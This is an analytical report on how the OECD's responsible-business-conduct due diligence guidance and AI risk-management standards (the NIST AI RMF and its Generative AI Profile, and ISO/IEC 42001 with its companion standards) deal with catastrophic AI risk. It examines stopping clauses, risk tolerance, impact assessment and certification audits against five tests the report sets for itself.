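# Joining responsible-business-conduct guidance to AI risk-management frameworks, and what happens to catastrophic risk

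## Business due diligence, enterprise risk management and catastrophic risk

Responsible business conduct (RBC) refers to the standards that governments recommend to companies for avoiding harm to people, the environment and society. Enterprise risk management is the company-wide process for ranking and handling risks to an organisation's objectives, such as a currency loss or a warehouse fire. Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) now deal with both. RBC standards cover the harm their systems may do to others, while a growing number of AI risk-management standards, many of which borrow from enterprise risk management, cover how companies run those systems. In February 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published guidance that joins the two sets of standards.

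Most of the harms in question are familiar, such as discrimination, loss of privacy or bad working conditions. Some people also fear that AI could cause very unlikely events that would kill large numbers of people. Joining the two traditions therefore raises the question, which neither had to address directly before, of whether such a risk gets its own rules or becomes another entry in a company's list of risks.

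### Due diligence for responsible business conduct

The central RBC text is the *OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct*. It dates from 1976, and the OECD (2023) published the current edition after 51 governments and the European Union revised it. Companies follow the Guidelines voluntarily, and no court enforces them, but the governments have made a binding commitment to promote them. Each government runs a National Contact Point, an office where anyone can bring a complaint against a company. The office offers mediation, must issue a final statement and can make recommendations.

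The OECD's (2018) *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Business Conduct*, the practical manual to the Guidelines, did not cover their chapters on science and technology, competition, or taxation. AI companies already had responsibilities under the chapters on human rights and consumers. Since 2023, governments have also recommended due diligence on the development, financing, sale, licensing, trade and use of technology itself, with attention to reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

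"Due diligence" here has nothing to do with the financial checks that precede a purchase. It is the continuing process by which a company identifies, prevents, mitigates and accounts for the harm it is involved in. RBC standards call that harm an adverse impact, and a potential adverse impact is what they call a risk. The OECD divides the process into six steps, which in practice overlap and repeat:

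1. Embed RBC in policies and management systems. The company publishes its commitments, gives senior managers and the board responsibility for them, and writes its expectations into contracts with suppliers.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential adverse impacts. A broad scan of the whole business comes first, then closer study of the areas where harm looks most likely and most serious.
3. Cease, prevent and mitigate adverse impacts.
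4. Track implementation and results.
5. Communicate how the company addresses its impacts.
6. Provide for remediation, or cooperate in it, where the company has caused or contributed to harm.

What a company should do at the third and sixth steps depends on how it is involved in the harm. It *causes* harm when its own activities are enough to produce it, as when a bank's lending model refuses applicants because of their ethnicity. The bank should stop and remedy the damage. A company *contributes* to harm when its activities combine with those of others to produce it, or when it facilitates or encourages someone else to do the harm. For example, a developer might remove the fraud filters from its chatbot to win customers, and swindlers might then use it. The contribution has to be substantial, which a company can judge by considering how far it raised the risk, how far it could or should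 have foreseen the harm, and what it did to reduce it. A company that contributes should end its contribution, help with the remedy, and use whatever leverage it has over the others. Harm can also be *directly linked* to a company's operations, products or services through a business relationship, without any contribution of its own. An insurer might buy an AI system whose training data came from a subcontractor that mistreats its data labellers. The insurer should press for change, though it does not owe the workers a remedy.

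These categories fit supply chains better than lone attackers. Under the OECD Guidelines, individual consumers do not generally count as business relationships, although a company can contribute to harm that consumers cause. So if a private person used a consumer chatbot to prepare an attack, responsibility would seem to depend only on whether the developer contributed to the harm. That depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable, which people will dispute when an event has no precedent.

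Because no company can address every impact at once, the OECD tells companies to rank impacts by severity and likelihood. Severity has three parts: scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how far it reaches) and irremediability (how far anyone can restore the victims or the environment to their earlier state). One of the three is enough to make a harm severe. For human rights, severity counts for more than likelihood. The OECD's example is a power facility, where measures against loss of life in a natural disaster may come first even though the disaster is less likely than other harms. People disagree about how far this rule can be relied on for extreme risks. Imminence is a secondary consideration: a factory whose wiring may start a fire any day can take priority over equally severe water contamination that nobody expects within five years.

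The instruction to stop is firm, but it applies only to activities that are already causing or contributing to harm. Even then, a company that faces operational, contractual or legal obstacles may draw up a roadmap for stopping. For harm that has not yet happened, the company makes plans to prevent and mitigate it. The OECD adds that in limited cases due diligence may help a company decide, as a last resort, not to go ahead because the risk is too high. It leaves the company to decide what level of risk is too high.

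### Enterprise risk management

The general standard for managing risk is ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) offers guidelines to organisations of any size and in any sector, and defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, so a surge in sales counts as well as a lost contract. In practice people usually express a risk as the consequences of an event combined with their likelihood. ISO gives this formula, as does ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways. ISO accepts objective and subjective estimates of likelihood, in numbers or in words, so people can estimate the likelihood of an event without statistics, even if it has never happened.

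In outline, an organisation first sets the scope of the process and the criteria for judging risks. It then identifies risks, analyses them and evaluates each against the criteria. If a risk does not meet the criteria, the organisation treats it, typically with controls, which ISO defines as measures that maintain or modify a risk. According to the standard, controls may not always have the intended effect. The organisation then monitors, reviews and records.

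The discussion below relies on three terms that are not among the eight ISO 31000 defines. A *risk register* lists each of an organisation's risks with its likelihood, consequence, owner and response. A bank with a customer chatbot might enter "chatbot gives wrong advice on mortgages", rate it likely and moderately costly, name the head of customer service as owner, and give human review of mortgage answers as the response. *Residual risk* is what remains once the controls are in place, here the wrong answers that reviewers miss. *Risk tolerance* is how much risk the organisation is prepared to bear in pursuit of its objectives. If the residual risk is within its tolerance, the bank accepts it. If not, the bank adds controls or withdraws the chatbot. Registers usually include a score for each entry so that managers can compare different kinds of risk, and the comparison depends heavily on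 how the scores are calculated.

### Harm to others and risk to the company

The OECD draws the main contrast between the traditions. It observes that for many companies, "risk" means primarily financial, operational or reputational risk to the company. In the Guidelines, the word means the likelihood of harm to people, the environment and society, an "outward-facing approach to risk".

However, ISO's idea of an objective is broad. The entry in InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009*, part of a terminology database for archivists, includes an ISO note that lists health and safety and environmental goals as examples. A company that makes public safety one of its objectives will therefore routinely include harm to the public in its risk register. ISO also loosened the wording of ISO 31000 in 2018 by removing a sentence from the 2009 edition that described risk as the effect of uncertainty on "an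 organization's objectives", though the scope of the standard is still risk "faced by organizations".

The remaining difference is who decides that a harm counts. In enterprise risk management, harm to outsiders matters when it would damage an objective the organisation has adopted or lead to lawsuits, fines or bad press, whereas in RBC it matters regardless. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to people who will never trace their illness back to it. The company may lose almost nothing, so the problem would rank low in a register that tracks only the company's losses. Due diligence would still require the company to find and fix it.

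Governments have nonetheless encouraged companies to include due diligence in enterprise risk management. The OECD Guidelines allow for this, provided that the company looks beyond material risks to itself and includes the risks of adverse impacts on others. This makes administrative sense, because companies tend to ignore processes that sit outside their normal decision-making. But once a company lists harm to outsiders in the same risk register as exchange-rate losses, managers will be tempted to handle it in the same way, with a score, an owner and a tolerance that the company sets for itself.

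### Why catastrophic risk strains both traditions

Catastrophic risk here means a chance of mass death or comparable damage to society, usually one that people judge unlikely in any one year. In two AI scenarios that come up often, a model gives a small group the help it needs to make and release a dangerous pathogen, or operators lose control of a highly capable system that then does large-scale damage. Business due diligence and enterprise risk management have both been applied to disasters before. The OECD Guidelines, for example, call for contingency plans against serious environmental and health damage, including accidents and emergencies. But engineers can learn from a long record of floods and chemical accidents, and no such record exists for the AI scenarios.

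The lack of a track record weakens both processes at their first step. The scan in due diligence draws on known risks, past misconduct, complaints, and reports by governments and civil society, and likelihoods in a risk register often come from experience. But years without a catastrophe are poor evidence of how likely one is. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 each year, the probability of ten years without one is about 90%. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the probability is 99.9%. Ten such years therefore hardly help to distinguish the two risks, though one is a hundred times the other. The closest the Guidelines come to an answer is a precautionary rule in the environment chapter. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, a company should not use the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The rule takes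 human health and safety into account, but it applies only where environmental damage is threatened, and it supports inexpensive precautions more readily than a halt.

Catastrophic harm can also be permanent. The last step of due diligence is remedy, and nobody can remedy mass death. RBC standards at least account for this, because they judge severity partly by whether a harm can be remedied. Enterprise risk management is less suited to permanent harm. Its cycle of monitoring and correction assumes the company will have another chance to get it right, and a company can lose no more than everything it has. Measured by the company's own financial objectives, an accident that kills a thousand people and bankrupts the company may look much the same as one that kills ten million.

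Catastrophic risk also complicates consultation, because nobody can say in advance who the victims will be. Companies are expected to consult the people a decision may hurt throughout due diligence, and the OECD suggests measuring the scope of a human rights impact by the number of people or the share of identifiable groups affected. A company can identify a factory's workers and neighbours, but the potential victims of an engineered pandemic include everyone, even people not yet born. Where direct consultation is impossible, the OECD allows companies to consult independent experts and civil society groups instead. The process can then continue, but none of those consulted has a particular claim to press, as a village downstream of a steel plant would. ISO's definition of a stakeholder includes anyone a decision can affect, so it covers all these people but is too broad to give a company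 much help in choosing whom to consult.

### Five tests of distinct treatment

A document gives catastrophic risk distinct treatment if it contains separate rules for it. The five tests below are this reference's own, and neither the OECD nor ISO uses them. A standard can fail all five and still do the job its drafters intended well. A "no" to the question about ranking and a "yes" to the other four indicate distinct treatment.

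1. Is catastrophic risk a named category with a threshold? A threshold could be a number of deaths or a sum of damage. Without one, two companies can look at the same danger and file it under different headings. The OECD notes that the Guidelines do not attempt to rank the severity of impacts, and calls severity context-specific.

2. Can low likelihood cancel extreme severity in the ranking? Where a company ranks by the two combined, a small enough likelihood can pull any consequence down the list. The OECD's preference for severity in human rights cases pushes the other way, without ruling the result out.

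3. Is there a stopping rule, that is, a stated condition under which development or deployment must halt? Advice to consider stopping as a last resort does not pass. Nor does a duty to cease harm that is already under way, since with a catastrophe that comes too late.

4. Are there methods of assessment for events that have never happened? Candidates include tests of what a model can do in dangerous fields, structured scenarios and expert forecasts. Permission to estimate a likelihood subjectively, which ISO gives, is not yet a method for doing it.

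5. Does anyone outside the company set or check the tolerance? A company that profits from an activity and bears only part of the possible damage has reason to tolerate more risk than the public would. National Contact Points provide some outside scrutiny, but they take up cases that someone brings and have no mandate to fix an acceptable level of risk beforehand. Governments have also been lenient with themselves about the quality of these offices: according to *The 2023 Update of the OECD Guidelines Sets Stronger Standards for Companies*, the revised procedures suggest ways to strengthen them but largely do not require specific improvements.

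## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a general guide to managing the risks of AI. Congress had directed it to do so in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's catalogue names Elham Tabassi (2023) as the author, but more than 240 organisations from business, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The framework is voluntary and intended for organisations of every size and sector, whether they build AI systems or only use them.

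NIST adapted its definition of risk partly from ISO 31000 and added that harm can fall on individuals, communities, organisations, society, the environment or the planet. Harm to strangers therefore counts even if a company has not made public safety one of its objectives, and on this point NIST is closer to the OECD than to ISO. The company still largely decides for itself how much of that harm is tolerable.

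### The four functions

NIST divides the work into four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and splits these into 72 subcategories. Most subcategories describe, in one sentence, something the organisation should have in place. NIST does not intend them as a checklist, and organisations may pick the ones that suit them. An online companion, the *Playbook*, suggests practical steps for each. To see how the functions fit together, suppose a company wants to sell an AI assistant that helps laboratory staff design experiments.

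Govern applies to the whole company. Before work on the assistant begins, the company should have written policies, trained staff, an inventory of its AI systems and a procedure for retiring them safely. Its executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. The company also uses its risk tolerance to decide how much risk management a project needs, and arranges to hear from people outside the team that builds the system.

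Under Map, the team describes what the assistant is for, who will use it, where, and under which laws. It documents the company's risk tolerance and estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact. For evidence, NIST points to expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, feedback from outsiders and "other data". The team might note that the assistant could suggest a procedure that injures a technician. It should also consider unintended uses, such as a customer seeking help with a dangerous pathogen. By the end of Map, the team should know enough to make a first decision on whether to build the assistant.

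If the company goes ahead, it turns to Measure, where it chooses tests, starting with the most significant risks, and records which risks it cannot or will not measure. Experts who did not build the assistant, or independent assessors, take part in regular assessments. For example, chemists might check a sample of the suggested procedures for dangerous errors. Before release, the company should be able to show that the residual risk is within its tolerance and that the assistant can fail safely, particularly when someone uses it beyond its knowledge limits.

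In the Manage function, the company acts on the results. It decides whether development or deployment should proceed and ranks the risks by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available. It then mitigates, transfers, avoids or accepts each important risk, and documents the residual risks for buyers and users. After launch, the company monitors the assistant and keeps a way to switch it off if its results do not fit the intended use.

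None of the 72 subcategories mentions catastrophe, so an organization would follow the same steps for an injured technician as for an epidemic. NIST discusses extreme risk only in the introductory part of the document.

### Requests before publication

Some people had asked NIST for much more. In a request for information issued before the first draft, NIST asked about the greatest challenges in managing AI risks. Jared Brown of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, replied that one challenge was evaluating effects that are long-term, improbable, systemic and high in impact. Brown wrote that such scenarios could be catastrophic or even existential for society, and that NIST should include tools and methods for evaluating them.

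In *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022), the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) urged NIST, which had by then released a first draft, to make low-probability, high-impact risks "a central element" of the framework. FAI thought the COVID-19 pandemic had shown the danger of not preparing for unlikely events. Its examples were autonomous weapons that attack civilians, and decision-support systems in energy, transport or healthcare that malfunction or are compromised by a cyberattack. Other researchers drafted guidance for including catastrophic-risk factors in the scope of risk assessments.

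NIST included part of this. The *Executive Summary* (2023) acknowledges that AI risks can be improbable as well as likely, and that they vary in time scale, reach and impact. These are the same four dimensions as in Brown's comment, though NIST may not have taken them from there. They are mentioned only in passing, not treated as a central element, and the tools and methods that Brown asked for are missing. However, the final text contains one passage on catastrophic risk that is stronger than anything in the OECD's 2018 due diligence manual.

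### The stopping clause

In the section before that passage, 1.2.2, NIST leaves others to decide how much risk is acceptable. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" because tolerance depends heavily on context. NIST says organisations should follow existing laws, regulations and professional guidelines, and define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves where there are none. It also concedes that, until people work out how to specify tolerances for AI, there may be contexts in which a risk-management framework is "not yet readily applicable". NIST does not name these contexts, but catastrophic risk is plausibly one, since companies have neither experience nor a settled convention for deciding how large a chance of mass death they may run.

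Under the stopping clause in section 1.2.3, if an AI system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", the company should safely stop developing and deploying it "until risks can be sufficiently managed". NIST gives three examples: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are actually occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present". The OECD, whose 2026 guidance has its own version of the clause, had earlier reserved its firm instruction to stop for harm that a company is already causing or contributing to. NIST's third example requires neither actual nor imminent harm, so a company may have to stop because of something that will probably never happen.

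But NIST does not define "catastrophic", and it is unclear when a risk counts as "present". If any chance of catastrophe counts, few general-purpose models could go ahead, because someone can always describe a chain of events in which a capable model contributes to a disaster. The clause adds little to the company's risk tolerance if it covers only chances above that tolerance. NIST presents catastrophic risk as an instance of an unacceptable level of risk, which supports the stricter reading. However, a few lines earlier it warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, and the halt lasts only until the company can manage the risk "sufficiently", which suggests that some chance of catastrophe can be acceptable.

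Suppose testers at the company with the laboratory assistant find that it sometimes helps a novice past a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. The safety team argues that a catastrophic risk is present. The sales team replies that the novice still lacks equipment, materials and practice, so the chance of an epidemic is remote. Both teams can cite the clause, and the executives who must choose between them also have a launch date and perhaps a competitor about to release a similar product. If the executives halt the project, they also decide a month later whether a new filter has made the risk manageable.

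A stopping rule only matters if it can sometimes stop managers who would rather continue. Here the managers decide what counts as catastrophic, whether the risk is present and when they have dealt with it, so they will nearly always be able to argue for continuing.

Other parts of the framework help somewhat. The company is supposed to document its risk tolerance under Map, which most users would work through before they test anything. It could commit at that point, for instance, not to sell any model that helps novices past certain steps. A commitment that specific is awkward to loosen once the results are in, and it gives the safety team something better to cite than the word "catastrophic". Assessors who did not build the system are also less invested in its release. There may also be outside pressure, since FAI expected that courts and insurers might treat reasonable use of the framework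 as part of the care a developer owes. A judge could then ask why a company ignored the clause, which gives the company some incentive to take it seriously, although the judge would normally ask only after the damage was done.

All of this depends on choices that NIST leaves to the company. The company can document a vague risk tolerance, use assessors from another department, and publish nothing. The clause can work if the company sets a precise threshold early and lets someone independent check it, but a company willing to do that would have little need for the clause.

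A company that adopts the framework by working through the tables, which is the natural way to do it, may also never come across the instruction to stop, because the closest equivalents among the 72 subcategories are general decisions on whether to proceed.

### Integration into enterprise risk management

In section 1.2.4, NIST advises organisations to integrate AI risk management into enterprise risk management and to treat AI risks together with other critical risks, such as cybersecurity and privacy. It expects this to be more efficient. The advice is sensible for most risks. NIST's examples of risks that AI shares with other software are the privacy of training data, the energy used in computing and the security of hardware and software, and companies already have staff and procedures for all of these.

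Catastrophic risk fits less well because the two clauses treat it differently. Under the stopping clause, it is a reason to halt, whatever other risks the company faces. Under the integration clause, it goes through the same process as every other risk, without exception. That process tends to put risks on a common measure. In a draft announced in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), for instance, NIST encourages organisations to express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks. A company could reconcile the two clauses, perhaps with a rule that nobody below the board may accept a risk of mass death, but it would have to devise the rule itself.

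### The Generative AI Profile

NIST expects organisations to adapt the framework to particular settings or technologies by means of "profiles". It wrote one itself for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1, came out in July 2024 in response to an executive order by President Biden. It describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

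- information or capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- confabulation, meaning false content that a system presents with confidence;
- dangerous, violent or hateful content;
- data privacy;
- environmental impacts;
- harmful bias or homogenisation;
- human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance and emotional entanglement;
- information integrity, chiefly misinformation and disinformation;
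- information security;
- intellectual property;
- obscene, degrading or abusive content;
- value chain and component integration, which concerns poorly vetted data and software from third parties.

CBRN comes first only because the list is alphabetical. It is the entry most obviously connected with mass death, though cyberattacks, which fall under information security, could in principle be catastrophic too. The twelve risks do not include operators losing control of a highly capable system. NIST limited the profile to risks that already had empirical evidence and left out "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems. This is a reasonable way to keep a practical document short, but it also excludes risks for which no track record can exist until it is too late. NIST writes that future updates may add some of these risks.

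The CBRN entry is cautious. Much of the relevant knowledge is already public, and NIST is concerned that language models could help people without scientific training find, analyse and combine it. Specialised biological and chemical design tools may add abilities that text-based models lack. But making and using CBRN weapons still takes expertise, materials and infrastructure, so the effect of AI depends on which of these obstacles holds attackers back. NIST cited studies in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offers. Those studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, which current systems have far surpassed, so they are weak evidence about the risk today. NIST partly anticipated this by recommending continued monitoring of what AI tools can contribute to weapons planning and of the data and tools they can access.

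The profile then lists suggested actions, each with an identifier and labels for the risks it addresses. More than a dozen actions under Govern carry the CBRN label. Probably the most useful for catastrophic risk is to draw up a test plan and a response policy before developing a highly capable model, and then to evaluate periodically whether the model could misuse CBRN information or offensive cyber capabilities. NIST also suggests making minimum thresholds part of the decision to deploy, though it sets none. It suggests that companies use threat modelling, in which staff work out how an attacker might proceed, and independent evaluations in proportion to the risk, and that they involve national security specialists where national security is at stake. It also suggests protecting whistleblowers who report a specific and well-substantiated danger to public safety, but someone worried about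 an unprecedented event may find that condition hard to meet.

The profile repeats the framework's stopping clause in altered form. One action is to re-evaluate the organisation's risk tolerance to account for unacceptable risk, with the framework's example of catastrophic risks that "are present" changed to "large-scale risks could occur". The new wording makes it clearer that the mere possibility of harm can be enough to make a risk unacceptable. However, "large-scale" is no better defined than "catastrophic", and a company that follows this action reconsiders its tolerance without necessarily halting anything. The next action is to devise a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. Such a plan is valuable because stopping a system that customers depend on takes preparation, but the company still has to decide when to use it.

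### The revision

NIST confirms on its main *AI Risk Management Framework* page that it is revising the framework, but it had not published a revised text by early December 2026. NIST also notes on its website that the White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, tasked it with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The most visible such reference in version 1.0 is a category under Govern that calls for workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the management of AI risk.

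The stopping clause therefore remains for now in the version that companies still use. The three deletions do not affect it, but NIST may make other changes, and it has not indicated what will happen to the passages on risk tolerance and catastrophe. NIST has committed to recording every change in a version table, so readers will be able to trace any alteration. Before the White House intervened, NIST had planned a formal review by 2028 at the latest.

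NIST is preparing a profile for critical infrastructure, such as energy and transport. Sheh and Stanley (2026) set out the plan that April in *Concept Note*. Operators need AI systems that behave predictably, resist deliberate interference, fail safely and degrade gracefully (lose functions gradually and visibly when conditions turn bad). The profile is meant to help operators pass these requirements on to developers and suppliers. FAI listed failures of this kind among its catastrophic risks in 2022, and better engineering should make them less likely. But Sheh and Stanley do not mention catastrophic risk, and they describe the aim as giving operators more confidence to deploy AI. Their plan also covers only the systems that operators install, so it contains little about developers whose models might help an attacker.

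Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, US agencies have had to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name* that the order keeps the existing legal definition and does not require anyone to rewrite older documents. NIST uses the new term in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice of 24 November that invites comments on a draft. Uplift is the difference between what people can do with a model's help and what they can do without it. The 2024 CBRN entry depends on this difference, and NIST is working on how to measure it in a document separate from the framework.

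### The five tests applied

NIST uses "catastrophic risk" as a trigger in the framework, but does not make it a named category or set a threshold for it in deaths or damage. The profile has a CBRN category, but it is defined by type of weapon, so it includes both a small poisoning and a pandemic.

A low likelihood can offset extreme severity in the ranking, because likelihood is part of the definition of risk and companies are to prioritise by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods". The last criterion could also push a danger down the list because nobody knows how to reduce it. But in its discussion of safety, NIST calls for "the most urgent prioritization" of risks that could cause serious injury or death, regardless of how likely they are. That should keep a lethal risk above a minor privacy fault, but it puts a risk to one worker on the same level as a risk to millions.

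The NIST framework includes a condition for stopping, which covers harm that has not yet happened and applies to both development and deployment. But the framework is voluntary, and the company interprets the condition.

The framework offers few methods for events that have never happened. NIST sensibly notes that being unable to measure a risk does not make it high or low. It suggests that companies consider ways of tracking risks that have no metrics yet, but does not describe any. The profile does better by including capability tests and threat modelling, but only for risks that had some supporting evidence in 2024.

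Nobody outside the company has to set or check its risk tolerance. Laws and industry norms may influence it. Under the profile, the company might also consult independent evaluators, national security specialists and stakeholder communities about what is unacceptable, but it can overrule them all.

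## ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion standards

Unlike NIST's framework, which is advice that companies can follow in whole or in part, ISO/IEC 42001 consists largely of requirements, so independent auditors can certify companies that meet them. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology, published the standard in 2023. India's national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), has the same text. The standard is for any organisation that provides or uses products or services involving AI, including developers of large models and banks with a chatbot.

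Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 involves an outside auditor, which the NIST framework does not require. How much this helps with catastrophic risk depends on what the auditor has to check.

### What a certificate attests

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard. A management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to try to get something done reliably. ISO has similar standards for quality (ISO 9001) and, with IEC, for information security (ISO/IEC 27001). They share a clause structure so that a company can run several together.

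These standards apply to the organisation, not to its products. A furniture factory with an ISO 9001 certificate has a process for finding and correcting defects, but its chairs may still be uncomfortable. A 42001 certificate means that an auditor found a working process at the company, with assigned responsibilities, assessments carried out by staff, and records of both. It does not mean that the company's models are safe or the remaining risk is low, because the standard sets no maximum level of risk.

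Companies hire certification bodies to issue certificates, because ISO does not issue them. Under clause 4.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, a company determines and documents the boundaries of its management system, and so chooses what the certificate will cover. The "organization" can be one part of a larger entity, in which case "top management" means the people who run that part. A developer might certify the business version of its chatbot and leave out the research division that trains new models, where some of the most serious risks would first appear. The certificate would be accurate, but a customer who saw only a logo on the developer's website could easily misread its scope. Anyone relying on a developer's certificate should read the scope statement first.

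### Risk assessment and treatment

The requirements that matter most for catastrophic risk are in clause 6. A company first sets criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones (6.1.1). Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company decides what those criteria are. In the risk assessment (6.1.2), it identifies risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives and assesses their potential consequences for the company, individuals and societies. It also estimates their "realistic likelihood" where applicable and determines the level of each risk. It then compares these levels with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first.

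Because the process starts from the company's objectives, as in ISO 31000, a company can leave out a risk without ever assessing it. An annex suggests eleven objectives, including safety, but companies do not have to adopt any of them. A developer whose only objectives are accuracy and uptime would have little reason, at this stage, to ask whether its model could help someone start an epidemic.

The word "realistic" is also awkward because people disagree about whether an event that has never happened is realistic, though the word is a sensible guard against far-fetched scenarios. "Where applicable" might help, since a company could decide that likelihood is no use for certain risks and rank them by severity alone. The standard permits this but does not recommend it.

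Repeated assessments must also be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". A coarse scale is one easy way to get consistency. If "very unlikely" means anything below 1 in 1,000, for example, two teams would probably give an engineered pandemic the same rating, but that rating would not distinguish a chance of 1 in 2,000 from a chance of 1 in 2 million.

Under clause 6.1.3, the company chooses how to treat each risk, decides which controls it needs, and compares them with the 38 reference controls in Annex A to check that it has not missed any. It does not have to adopt all 38, and it may design its own. It records the outcome in a *statement of applicability*, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. "Designated management" then approves the treatment plan and accepts the residual risk. The standard does not specify how senior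 these managers must be, so the same product manager could accept a risk of mass death as well as a risk of bad mortgage advice.

### Effects on individuals and societies

Clause 6.1.4 adds a second assessment, in which the company has to consider what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups of individuals and societies, rather than to its own interests. The assessment takes into account deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse. Under four controls in Annex A.5, the company sets up a process, documents the results and keeps them for a defined period, assesses effects on individuals and groups, and assesses effects on society. A company can leave out an Annex A control if it justifies doing so, but it must still carry out the assessment.

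Under the fairly broad guidance in Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001, companies should consider physical and psychological well-being, human rights, public health and national security, and analyse how people might misuse a system to harm society. The examples are milder than that list might suggest, and include election disinformation, bias in criminal justice and unfair access to loans. The passage on deaths refers to malfunctions in systems such as self-driving cars. The standard does not mention catastrophic or irreversible harm.

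One sentence in clause 6.1.4 links the two assessments, requiring the company to "consider" the results of the impact assessment in the risk assessment. Suppose the company with the laboratory assistant finds that a malicious customer could use it to grow a dangerous virus, and writes in the impact assessment that many people might die. The risk team must consider this, but it might then rate the consequences as extreme and the likelihood as remote, arrive at a medium level of risk, and find that the company's criteria allow medium risks with a manager's approval. The OECD's 2026 guidance lists these clauses beside its own step for identifying harm, and the company has looked beyond its own interests, as the OECD would want, but it has still made the decision using criteria it wrote itself.

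Most companies will find less dramatic risks. Schellman, an audit firm, describes the assessments of StackAware, a company that uses OpenAI's speech-recognition service. The concerns included political bias, copyright infringement and model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when models learn from other models' output. The standard suits a company like this well.

Clause 8 puts the plans into operation. The company repeats the risk assessment and the impact assessment at intervals it chooses and when there are significant changes. It carries out the treatment plan, checks that it works, and revises it if it doesn't. Significant changes that "are proposed or occur" call for a new risk assessment, but only changes "proposed to occur" call for a new impact assessment. This difference may be a drafting accident. Read literally, though, the clause would require the company to reassess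 the risk, but not necessarily the effects on society, if customers discovered that an existing model could do something dangerous that nobody had planned.

### ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42005

Two companion standards explain how to carry out the assessments. Both offer guidance instead of requirements.

ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, came out in February 2023, and Europe adopted it unchanged in CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024). It follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds advice on AI, although for several of the principles it gives no specific guidance beyond ISO 31000. The purpose of risk management is still "the creation and protection of value", and the organisation's governing body still defines its overall risk appetite.

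Some of the additions would help with unprecedented events. CEN-CENELEC's text says that historical information about AI can be limited and that expectations can change quickly. It advises organisations to set up ways to spot emerging risks, follow new research and track how people use their systems. It adds that AI may affect more people than an organisation first foresaw, including other parts of society. A company that followed this advice would be more likely to notice, for instance, a new paper showing that models like its own can help with virology. However, the text's main advice on the limited history is to "take this into account", and the clauses on principles and on the organisational framework do not mention catastrophic, rare or irreversible harm.

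ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment, followed in May 2025. The British edition is BSI's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025). Clause 6.1.4 of 42001 requires a company to have an assessment process but gives little detail on how to run it. 42005 supplies much of the missing detail, including when to assess, who is responsible and how to get approval, along with a taxonomy of harms and benefits and a template. Its introduction lists harmful, unfair or discriminatory outcomes, environmental harm and job losses as concerns, but does not mention catastrophe.

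The final draft by ISO/IEC has a clause on thresholds for sensitive uses, restricted uses and "impact scales", which would be the natural place for a company to define catastrophic harm. The draft defines a sensitive use as one that can have a "significant adverse impact" on individuals, groups or societies, which would cover both a system that wrongly refuses people loans and one that could help start a pandemic. The draft also allows a company to assess only its "high-risk" systems, as long as it documents what it means by high-risk.

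A more serious problem is that the draft's definition of foreseeable misuse may not cover deliberate attacks. The definition covers uses that the developer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". ISO/IEC took it from a safety guide, and its examples of users are the elderly, children and people with disabilities. It works well for a child who takes medical advice from a chatbot. But a terrorist is not obviously an intended user, so a company could argue that the definition excludes a deliberate attack. For a chatbot meant for the general public, the opposite argument is equally strong, because the public includes a few people who want to do harm.

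Foreseeability became more prominent in the last stage of drafting. The clause on effects was headed "Actual and potential impacts" in the draft and is headed "Actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts" in BSI's edition. The change makes little difference for most harms, but it gives a sceptical manager one more reason to leave out an unprecedented event.

### What an auditor would examine

Suppose the company with the laboratory assistant applies for a 42001 certificate, and its model can help a novice with some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon.

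The auditor would begin by checking the records for an impact assessment that covers foreseeable misuse. If the product is for biologists and the assessment does not mention biological misuse, the auditor would have good grounds for recording a *nonconformity*, meaning a failure to meet a requirement. The auditor could then check that staff used the impact assessment's findings in the risk assessment and compared the risk with the company's criteria, and that the right manager accepted the remaining risk. If the statement of applicability includes a filter for dangerous requests, the company should be able to show that the filter is running and that it has been tested. Clause 7.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 also requires evidence that the people doing the work are competent. This may be the most useful thing to check, because a software company can easily have no staff who understand virology.

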